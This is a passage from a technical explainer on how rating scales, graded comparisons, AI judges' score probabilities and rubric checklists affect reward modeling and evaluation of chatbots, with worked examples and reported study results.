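|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 46% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 42% | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 40% | 0.41 |

Both measures of reliability rose with the number of points, but the correlation with self-esteem fell, as did the correlation with confidence in handling problems (from 0.41 to 0.33). This matches Cronbach's warning, although correlations with several other traits, such as conscientiousness, hardly changed. The confidence questionnaire also used a four-point scale, so people's habits in using four-point scales may have made the two sets of answers look more alike. The two reliability columns use different formulas, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of styles alone.

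Kutscher and Eid then let the same people choose a scale and answer again. About 24% chose four points, 46% chose six and 30% chose eleven. The share using the scale roughly as intended rose to between 55% and 58%. Among those who chose eleven points, reliability after modeling styles was 0.82, compared with 0.72 when researchers had assigned that scale. Some of this improvement could come from practice, because everyone used their chosen scale second. But the choices suggest that one length doesn't suit everyone.

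Even people who use a long scale sensibly may not use all of it. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* (Kutscher, Crayen and Eid, 2017) analyzed how 7,036 Australian employees rated five aspects of their jobs from 0 to 10. The largest of three groups, with 40% of employees, distinguished up to six levels. The other two distinguished fewer and favored the extremes.

Kutscher and colleagues concluded that two to six points might be more suitable, but everyone in the survey used the same 11-point scale. The data therefore can't show that a shorter scale would have worked better. They also count a point as avoided if, in their model, it is not the most likely answer at any level of satisfaction. Such a point can still be informative if people choose it more often at some levels than at others.

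These results apply only partly to feedback on chatbots. A well-being questionnaire measures people, so a person's style of answering gets mixed up with their well-being. Chatbot feedback measures the chatbot's responses, and one annotator can rate many of them. If she adds a point to every rating, the order of the responses stays the same, although combining her ratings with other people's can cause problems, as a later section explains. A developer choosing a scale should therefore check whether its ratings predict something else, such as choices between the same responses, as well as whether repeated ratings agree.

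The best categories may also change during training. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, trained simulated robots using ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". An earlier method set fixed boundaries between categories and pushed the predicted reward of every behavior toward the middle of its category. That method performed worse when the number of categories was not close to optimal.

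Kharyal and colleagues instead take one example from each category, rank the examples by predicted reward and penalize differences between the ranks and the ratings. This uses only the order of the categories, so raters can split or merge them during training. Early on, when most behavior is poor, they can use several grades of "bad", then later merge those grades and add new ones at the top. A similar approach could suit chatbots, whose responses also tend to move toward the top of a fixed scale as they improve.

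### Do AI judges use finer scales better?

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to rate responses. The model can use a 100-point scale without fatigue, but it may not be able to distinguish 100 levels of quality.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales running from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, each scored 150 items from six public benchmarks on all three scales. The researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately, then measured agreement between the two sets of averages with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the sets are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group gives consistently higher scores than the other.

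| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement overall and on four of the six tasks, but the 0–10 scale did best on chatbot answers, the task closest to ordinary feedback. Each task had only 25 items, so a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.15, and chance could easily account for the differences between scales on the chatbot task. The overall differences were also small in practical terms. The two panels' scores differed by an average of 11.1% of the range on the 0–5 scale, 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100.

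This experiment provides little evidence about the best number of points, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could give 3.5 or 3.75 out of 5. The experiment therefore compared ranges of numbers, and the results suggest that people and models differ more in how they use some ranges than others.

The range also changed the models' own judgements. After Li and colleagues converted all scores to run from 0 to 1, a model's scores on the three scales agreed almost perfectly for moral choices, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the average was only 0.74 for chatbot answers. A model's score of 8 out of 10 is therefore not always equivalent to its score of 80 out of 100.

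*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares scale lengths more directly. AI judges rated conversations for qualities such as coherence and naturalness on three-, five- and seven-point scales. Five points gave modestly higher reliability than three, with values between 0.90 and 0.95. Seven points gave no consistent further gain and sometimes lowered reliability. These results resemble those for people and have the same weakness, which is that a reliable judge can still be consistently wrong.

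AI judges may distinguish even fewer levels. *ELITR-Bench* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2024), a benchmark for AI meeting assistants, used GPT-4 to score answers from 1 to 10. Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026) report in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* that these GPT-4 scores formed only three distinct groups when compared with human scores: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. They therefore used a scale from 0 to 2 for their own AI judge.

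That result covers one older model on one kind of task, so it doesn't set a general limit of three levels. It also doesn't show that a three-point scale would be better. The top group covered half of the original scale, so the judge separated poor answers more finely than good ones, and offering fewer points would not help it separate the good ones.

### Averaging a judge's score probabilities

Developers can get finer scores from an AI judge without adding points to the scale. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. When the judge is about to write a score, it may give "4" a probability of 60%, "3" a probability of 30% and "5" a probability of 10%. The usual method records only the likeliest score, 4. An alternative is to calculate the average,

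$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s\,p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$. Here it is 3.8.

In the burn example, a five-point rating gave responses B and C the same score of 4. Suppose an AI judge produces the probabilities above for B, but for C gives 30% to "5" and 10% to "3". The most likely score is 4 for both, but the average is 3.8 for B and 4.2 for C, so averaging ranks C higher. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the most likely score can give the same result for very different sets of probabilities. Averaging keeps more of the information, although it treats all steps on the scale as equal.

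In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the extra detail is accurate. They used four language models from 2024 to judge pairs of responses with known human preferences. Averaging did better than taking the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and tasks. The table shows results on the RewardBench dataset when two of the models scored each response separately, without writing out their reasoning first. A tie counts as half correct.

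| Judge | Points on scale | Accuracy with likeliest score | Ties with likeliest score | Accuracy with average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 84.0% | 17% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 81.7% | 20% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 72.2% | 35% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 72.0% | 24% | 79.3% |

Breaking ties explains nearly all of the improvement. On the nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied for 17% of pairs, and the average scores picked the right response in 72% of those. Since a tie already earns half credit, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

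Increasing the scale from 9 points to 99 did not raise accuracy for either judge, and GPT-4o produced more ties on the 99-point scale. An average of several scores on the 9-point scale was therefore much more useful than a single score on the 99-point scale.

These accuracies only measure whether the judge orders the responses correctly. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect how strongly people agree with each other. On a second dataset, MT-Bench, they compared each judge's predicted strength of preference with the share of people who preferred each response. Averaging reduced GPT-4o's mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. Part of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the most likely scores can only predict a win, a loss or a tie, while averages can also predict a slight preference.

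Averaging works for yes/no judgements too. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to check AI reasoning, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". Two answers may score 0.55 and 0.98 even though the judge would most likely write "yes" for both. The study's main comparisons use this probability because yes/no verdicts alone produce many ties and lose most of the ranking information.

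Averaging is less useful if the judge reasons before it answers. The reasoning usually settles on one conclusion before the judge writes a score, so nearly all of the probability goes to one number. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation first, the typical spread of its scores fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench with averaged scores fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Reasoning did help the smaller models when they compared two responses directly. The tests used only short explanations, so they don't show that reasoning harms current models, which often reason at length.

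A developer can also run the judge several times and average the scores it writes. Each run can follow a different line of reasoning, so the average reflects disagreement between runs. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared this with taking one score from the judge's most likely output. Averaging gave the highest correlation with human scores for every judge and setup tested. The gains were modest, from 0.635 to 0.666 in one case and from 0.273 to 0.346 in another. Averaging works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, but it costs more because the judge has to run repeatedly.

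Neither kind of averaging removes a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Scores with more than one digit can also cause a technical error. Some models write "85" as two tokens, "8" and then "5". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can cause broad misbehavior, checked for this before using a Qwen model as a judge on a scale from 0 to 100. A program that averaged only the first token would have read a score of 85 as 8. It would then have rejected every response for falling below the study's minimum coherence score, without reporting an error. The researchers instead had the judge write out the complete score, which avoided the problem but produced mostly round numbers. A scale from 1 to 9 also avoids the problem, because every score is a single digit.

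## How can "slightly better" and "much better" be used in training?

In a graded comparison, the annotator picks the better of two responses and says how much better it is, for example "slightly better", "better" or "much better".

Grades mainly describe the size of a preference, but they can also reveal the order of the responses. In the burn example, suppose the judge calls a lead of less than 0.3 "slightly better", a lead of 0.3 to 0.5 "better" and anything larger "much better". She finds D slightly better than C, better than B and much better than A. These three answers put all four responses in order, although she never compared A, B and C with one another. Three plain choices would have shown only that D is best. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning in *ResponseRank* to argue that preference strength should help reward models generalize. Kharyal and colleagues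 cite earlier research in which graded comparisons outperformed plain choices.

Graded comparisons also show differences that separate ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses on five-point scales and then compared them. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of pairs.

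### How Llama 3 merged its grades

Developers often collect grades but use little of the information in them. For example, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators graded each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta trained its reward model, and later the chatbot, only on pairs in the top two grades, and the loss treated those two grades alike.

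Discarding close pairs removes many unreliable labels, but close choices also provide the most information about the size of a preference. It also removes pairs in which one response is reliably a little better, perhaps because it is better organized. The reward model then has to learn the value of good organization from pairs whose responses also differ in some more important way. This probably matters more as chatbots improve and fewer of their answers are clearly bad.

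Merging the top two grades also erases the difference between a solid improvement and the correction of a dangerous error.

Meta used the grades in the loss for Llama 2 but removed them for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

### Three adjustments to the Bradley-Terry loss

Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The ordinary loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, whatever the grade. Developers have adjusted it in three ways:

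$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

$$\text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

$$\text{soft label: } -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The developer picks the number for each grade. *Llama 2* (2023) introduced the margin, with values such as 3 for the strongest grade and 0 for the weakest. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, where $m$ is 1, 2 or 3. For soft labels, a developer might set $p$ to 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.85 for "better" and 0.95 for "much better".

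A simple case shows what each adjustment assumes. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the first of two responses, 25% prefer the second, and all of them give the same grade. The ordinary loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.10. The adjusted losses are lowest at these gaps:

| Grade that everyone gives | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Better | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
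| Much better | 3.70 | 1.10 | 0.97 |

With the margin, each step up in grade adds about one unit of reward. The developer therefore assumes that the grades are evenly spaced and fixes the size of each step in advance.

The scaled loss requires no assumption about distance. It counts each "much better" answer as three "slightly better" answers. This makes no difference here because all the answers have the same weight. If the majority said "much better" and the minority said "slightly better", the weighted odds would be 9 to 1 and the best gap would be 2.20.

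Soft labels treat a grade as a prediction of how many people would agree. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a soft label is an estimate of the true choice probability, which researchers can obtain by averaging several people's votes. One person's grade doesn't measure agreement in this way. For example, nearly everyone might agree that fixing a typo makes a response slightly better. A label of 0.75 would then be too low as a probability, although the small reward gap it produces might be right.

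The losses also differ when annotators are unanimous. The margin and scaled losses keep falling as the gap grows, while the soft label for "much better" stops it at 2.94. Soft labels can accommodate ties as well. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) presents a loss in which each answer is a number from 0 to 1, so developers can keep pairs labeled "same as" instead of discarding them. (A later section covers its experiment with coarser and finer labels.)

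### Do the adjustments help?

The evidence for these adjustments is modest. In Meta's tests for Llama 2, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and a larger margin helped more. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels did not help a reward model tell similar responses apart, while a margin helped slightly. This fits the table above, where soft labels shrink the gaps and margins widen them.

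Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same data with different losses. The models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The model trained with the scaled loss reached 92.7%, and one trained on the separate helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%. These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored highest on RewardBench itself.

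They suspected that the margin loss penalizes correct predictions too heavily. If annotators rate one response "much better" and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. But a gap of 1 may be too small for such a pair, and the margin is meant to widen it. A wider gap doesn't raise a model's RewardBench score, because the benchmark only tests which response the model scores higher.

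Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points, so any advantage from the grades was too small to detect.

### The ordered logit model

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues estimate the distances between grades from the data. They assume that an annotator perceives the reward difference $\Delta$ plus some logistic noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. Thresholds $\zeta$ separate the intervals. The probability of a grade is

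$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - \Delta).$$

Statisticians call this an ordered logit model. With a single threshold at zero it is the Bradley-Terry model, and with two thresholds equally far from zero it is the Rao-Kupper model for ties.

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the first response's reward is higher by 2:

| Grade of the first response | Interval | Calculation | Probability |
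|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | below −3 | σ(−5) | 0.7% |
| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | σ(−3.5) − σ(−5) | 2.3% |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | σ(−2.5) − σ(−3.5) | 4.7% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(−1.5) − σ(−2.5) | 10.7% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | σ(−0.5) − σ(−1.5) | 19.5% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | σ(1) − σ(−0.5) | 35.4% |
| Much better | above 3 | 1 − σ(1) | 26.9% |

The difference of 2 falls in the interval for "better", but annotators give that grade only 35% of the time. Even a perfect reward model could not predict the exact grade of such a pair more often than that.

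Training minimizes $-\log P$ of the observed grade by adjusting the rewards and the thresholds together. If annotators call fairly small improvements "much better", the outer thresholds move inward. The distance between two adjacent thresholds estimates the width of the grade between them, in the same unit as the rewards.

We can calculate how much the grades add. The baseline is again an annotator who reports the perceived difference exactly. With the thresholds above, the shares of Fisher information are:

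| Reward difference | Kept by a plain choice | Kept by seven grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 97% |
| 2 | 31% | 93% |
| 3 | 14% | 84% |

Grades help most when one response is clearly better, because plain choices are then nearly unanimous and show little about how much better it is. When the difference is 2, one graded answer is about as useful for estimating its size as three plain choices. This is a best case, because it assumes that we know the thresholds and that people's answers follow the model.

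The model also assumes that every annotator uses the same thresholds on every prompt. If that were true, grades could help a reward model pass the trade-off test, but nothing in the data guarantees it. (A later section considers alternatives, such as asking what people would pay.)

Afsharrad and colleagues call their approach the first principled framework for using such grades in reward models, but the statistics are older. Agresti's *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (1992) described models for weak, moderate and strong preferences that reduce to Bradley-Terry when only two answers are possible. The new part seems to be learning the thresholds together with a language model's rewards.

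### Why the thresholds need regularization

Without a further constraint, training can make the rewards and thresholds grow without limit. The pair above has a reward difference of 2 and the label "better", which the model gives a probability of 35%. Doubling every reward and threshold makes the difference 4 and the interval 3 to 6, and the probability rises to 61%. Multiplying everything by ten instead raises it to 99%. The loss keeps falling even though the difference stays at the same relative position between the thresholds.

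Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this happens whenever every training pair falls in its correct interval, which a large model can approach by memorizing its data. Pairs in the wrong interval have the opposite effect, since scaling up increases their loss. The same problem arises with the perfectly consistent judge, whose choices imply an infinite reward gap.

Their solution is to regularize the thresholds by adding a penalty, $\lambda\sum_k \zeta_k^2$, to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. This also limits the rewards, because they have to fit between the thresholds. Thresholds and rewards both kept growing in runs without the penalty, but stabilized when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or 1. The penalty therefore helps determine the unit of reward, so a gap of 1 can mean different things in models trained with different penalties.

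### Results on two benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets with seven grades from −3 to +3. They started from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) and tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Each loss was therefore tested in 12 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark.

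Three of the six losses learn thresholds. One is the ordered logit loss with symmetric thresholds, so that "better" and "worse" lie at equal distances from zero. Another lets the two sides differ. The third, called all-threshold, adds a separate penalty at every threshold instead of calculating the probability of a grade. The table averages each loss's total scores over the 12 settings:

| Loss | Average score | Settings won |
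|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric model did best overall, but a simpler loss did best in four settings, and the other two threshold methods scored lower on average than the scaled and margin losses. In the seven settings where the symmetric model did best, it beat the best simpler loss by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points.

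Chance could explain many of these differences, since Afsharrad and colleagues trained with only one random seed. The asymmetric model only adds three thresholds to the symmetric one and can reproduce the symmetric solution exactly, yet it scored 3.5 points lower on average. Three extra thresholds seem unlikely to do that much harm, so some of the gap probably comes from variation between training runs.

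The 12 settings do not include the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so they can't show how much the grades themselves contribute. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the ordinary and symmetric models once, using Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the ordinary model gave the worse response a higher reward in 433 cases and the symmetric model in 282, a reduction of 35%. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, so 282 errors means 90.6% correct, but the score reported in the main results for the same combination is 84.3%. RewardBench averages over four categories of unequal size, which explains some of this discrepancy but probably not all.

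### How serious are the errors?

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the size of each model's ranking errors. When the ordinary model ranked a pair wrongly, it gave the worse response a reward that was 3.827 higher on average. For the symmetric model, the average gap was 0.501, which is 87% lower. They conclude that the symmetric model mostly errs by small margins.

But the two models may use different scales. Dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing the order of any two responses. The symmetric model's penalty on thresholds, which the ordinary loss lacks, keeps its rewards smaller. Longer training may widen the difference. Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models overfitted their HelpSteer2 comparisons after a single pass through the data. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes and chose the version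 that ordered validation pairs most accurately, which ignores the size of the gaps between rewards.

The reward scale also matters less in training than it seems. The formula for the best policy divides the reward by $\beta$, so developers can offset rewards that are 7.6 times too large by making $\beta$ 7.6 times larger. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap on correctly ranked pairs, or first rescale both models to fit new choices.

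Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on scale. For random pairs of responses, it takes the absolute difference in true utility and the absolute difference in predicted reward, and calculates the correlation between them:

$$\text{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big).$$

Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves this Pearson distance correlation unchanged. It measures only the size of differences between responses, so researchers also need accuracy to check the order. It also requires the true utilities, which are available in simulations but generally not for real responses.

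### Can the model predict the grade?

A more direct test is whether the model predicts the grade that annotators gave. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric model was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one grade 72.5% of the time. For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues took models trained with the simpler losses and fitted thresholds to their rewards afterwards. The last row shows the result of always guessing "about equal", if the test pairs have the same mix of grades as the whole dataset:

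| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Always "about equal" | about 22% | about 55% | about 1.4 |

The symmetric model beats the constant guess, so it has learned something about preference strength. The other three do worse than the constant guess, so they are a poor standard of comparison. They may do worse partly because Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the later thresholds on pairs the reward models had already trained on, where the gaps are probably larger than on new pairs.

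Afsharrad and colleagues give more prominence to higher figures, about 55% exact and 85% within one grade. These figures come from the validation set of a different dataset, HelpSteer3, and the team also used validation data to choose which version of a model to keep. The test figures are a more reliable guide to performance on new pairs.

Accuracy is unlikely to get near 100%, because people disagree about grades. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between individual annotators at 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs where even those grades were far apart. However, selecting similar grades raises agreement almost by definition.

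HelpSteer2 annotators could not choose "about equal". Wang and colleagues produced that label by averaging three annotators' grades and rounding the result. If two annotators grade one response "slightly better" and the third grades the other "slightly better", the average is ⅓, which rounds to 0, or "about equal". The ordered logit model treats this label as a small perceived difference, although it often results from disagreement between annotators.

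### Why shifted labels did little harm

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the symmetric model's robustness by corrupting its training labels. In one experiment, they moved labels by one grade. Even when they moved every label, the model averaged 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% with clean labels. They describe this shift as systematic noise and say the learned thresholds absorb it.

But each label moved up or down at random with equal probability, so the shifts largely cancelled out. A "slightly better" became "about equal" half the time and "better" the other half, which still favors the right response on average, and no preference changed direction. The benchmark also tests only which response ranks higher, so it would not reveal much of the damage to information about how much better that response is.

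Replacing labels with random grades did more harm. Three of the seven grades would reverse any given preference, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of preferences. This lowered the average to 75.7%, and replacing all the labels lowered it to 53.2%, close to chance.

A truly systematic error, such as annotators exaggerating every preference by one grade, would be a different test because it would merge "better" and "much better" at the top of the scale. Learned thresholds could adjust to the new meaning of "better", but they couldn't separate the merged grades.

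### Stated strength and agreement

Kaufmann and colleagues tested how useful stated grades are with 30 training runs per method, which reduces the effect of chance on the results. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. It uses only the order of the grades, so it doesn't need a fixed distance between them or a threshold shared by all annotators.

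Stated strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). When the researchers measured strength by how far the four annotators agreed, the gain was 3.0 points. They suggest that stated strength helped less because self-reports are noisy and because one of the two grades was much more common, which left fewer comparisons to rank against each other. The result might differ with more grades. But for a developer who can afford four answers per pair, agreement among annotators may be a better guide to preference strength than their stated strength.

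## Do rubric checklists recover fine differences in quality?

A checklist, which AI developers usually call a rubric, replaces one judgement about a response with many yes/no questions. Each answer is as coarse as a thumbs-up, but together they might produce a fine score. HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots handle medical conversations, uses this format. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria for the test, or nearly ten per conversation.

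### How many scores are possible?

A checklist of $K$ equally weighted criteria has $K+1$ possible scores, from 0 to $K$. Unequal weights allow up to $2^K$ scores, one for each combination of criteria met. Five criteria give 6 possible scores with equal weights and up to 32 with unequal weights.

Having more distinct totals doesn't guarantee more information about quality. If five yes/no criteria have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each of the 32 possible patterns gets its own total. But a response that meets only the last criterion scores 16 and beats a response that meets the other four, which scores 15. The totals rank responses correctly only if the weights reflect what people value.

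Five yes-or-no criteria allow 32 patterns of answers, but many of these may never occur. Suppose the criteria all measure the same quality without error and differ only in how demanding they are. Any response that meets a hard criterion then meets all the easier ones, so only 6 patterns are possible and the checklist is equivalent to a single rating with six categories.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model with weighted checklists. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

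$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall earned 0.9. With these weights, missing one essential criterion costs exactly as much as missing one important and one optional criterion, so ties can still occur.

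The choice of weights can also decide which response wins. One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause harm. One response might apply the formula and recommend the full 780, while another recommends 150 without any explanation. The first would win by 7 points to 5 with the rubric's numerical weights, but the safer response would win by 1.9 to 1.7 with the weights Gunjal and colleagues used in training.

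### Item response theory

Item response theory offers a way to estimate weights from data. Test designers use it to score exams in which some questions are harder or more revealing than others. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z) = \sigma\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big).$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. (If every $a_j$ is 1, this is the Rasch model.)

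Consider two more answers to the burn question, E and F. Both address the question accurately but give no concrete steps. E is short, while F is too long but warns when to see a doctor. Each meets three of the five criteria, so a simple count treats them as equal. Suppose the criteria have these parameters:

| Criterion | Difficulty $b$ | Discrimination $a$ | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | −2 | 1 | yes | yes |
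| Is accurate | −1 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Gives concrete steps | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Warns when to see a doctor | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| Stays under 150 words | 0 | 0.5 | yes | no |

Suppose also that quality is normally distributed across responses, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable quality of a response is then the $z$ that solves

$$\sum_j a_j c_j = z + \sum_j a_j\,\sigma\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big).$$

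The left side is the sum of the discriminations of the criteria that the response meets, which is 3.5 for E and 5 for F. The right side rises with $z$, so a larger sum always means a higher estimate. Solving the equation gives an estimated quality of −0.06 for E and 0.60 for F. The same parameters give estimates of 0.38 for C and 1.02 for D, which tied with four ticks each in the original example.

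These estimates are very uncertain because five verdicts contain little information. Even if the parameters are right, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.66, and the chance that F is better than E is only about 76%.

With the logistic curve, difficulty affects the size of the gaps between responses but not how the responses rank. A response's rank depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria it meets, so the model is still a weighted checklist, with weights that come from data instead of a rubric writer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a normal curve instead. Difficulty then affects the ranking too, because a surprising verdict, such as a good response failing an easy criterion, can move the estimate much further than it could with the logistic curve. The method trains a small network to predict each criterion's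 difficulty and discrimination from its text, so it can handle rubrics it has never seen.

### Criteria that add little

Item response theory also shows which criteria are useful. In the logistic version, the Fisher information that a criterion provides about quality is

$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\,P_j(z)\big(1-P_j(z)\big).$$

A criterion that nearly every response meets has a $P_j$ close to 1, so it provides almost no information. The burn checklist suits average responses better than excellent ones:

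| Criterion | Information about an average response ($z=0$) | Information about an excellent response ($z=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Is accurate | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Gives concrete steps | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Warns when to see a doctor | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Stays under 150 words | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The total falls from about 1.3 to 0.6, and 70% of that 0.6 comes from the warning. So a rubric loses resolution as a chatbot improves, just as a rating scale does when most responses reach the top category.

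In practice, most criteria don't distinguish between the responses that developers compare. Yazdani and colleagues had three language models write groups of responses to the same prompts. Depending on the model and dataset, 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. The share was highest on RaR-Science, the science dataset of Gunjal and colleagues. Its rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, and only about one or two per rubric received different verdicts for different responses.

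Redundant criteria are a different problem, because they seem to add information when they don't. The bicarbonate rubric has one criterion for using the right formula and another for showing the calculation. Many responses will meet both or neither, so a simple count can reward almost the same merit twice. Item response theory also double-counts, because it assumes that verdicts are independent once we know a response's quality. If we list the burn warning twice in different words, F's estimate rises from 0.60 to 1.01, although the judge has learned nothing new about F.

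Yazdani and colleagues checked this assumption. Their quality estimates explained most of the dependence between verdicts, but not all of it for criteria with similar wording. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% had verdicts that agreed more than the model could explain, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance.

### Ties in group-relative training

Developers often train on rubric scores with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The chatbot writes several responses to one prompt, and training compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

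$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two responses have the same reward, they also have the same advantage, so the rewards favor neither. If the whole group ties, every advantage is zero and the chatbot learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt.

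For the four original burn responses, the advantages are:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | −1.48 | −0.11 | 0.28 | 1.31 |
| Number of criteria met | −1.51 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
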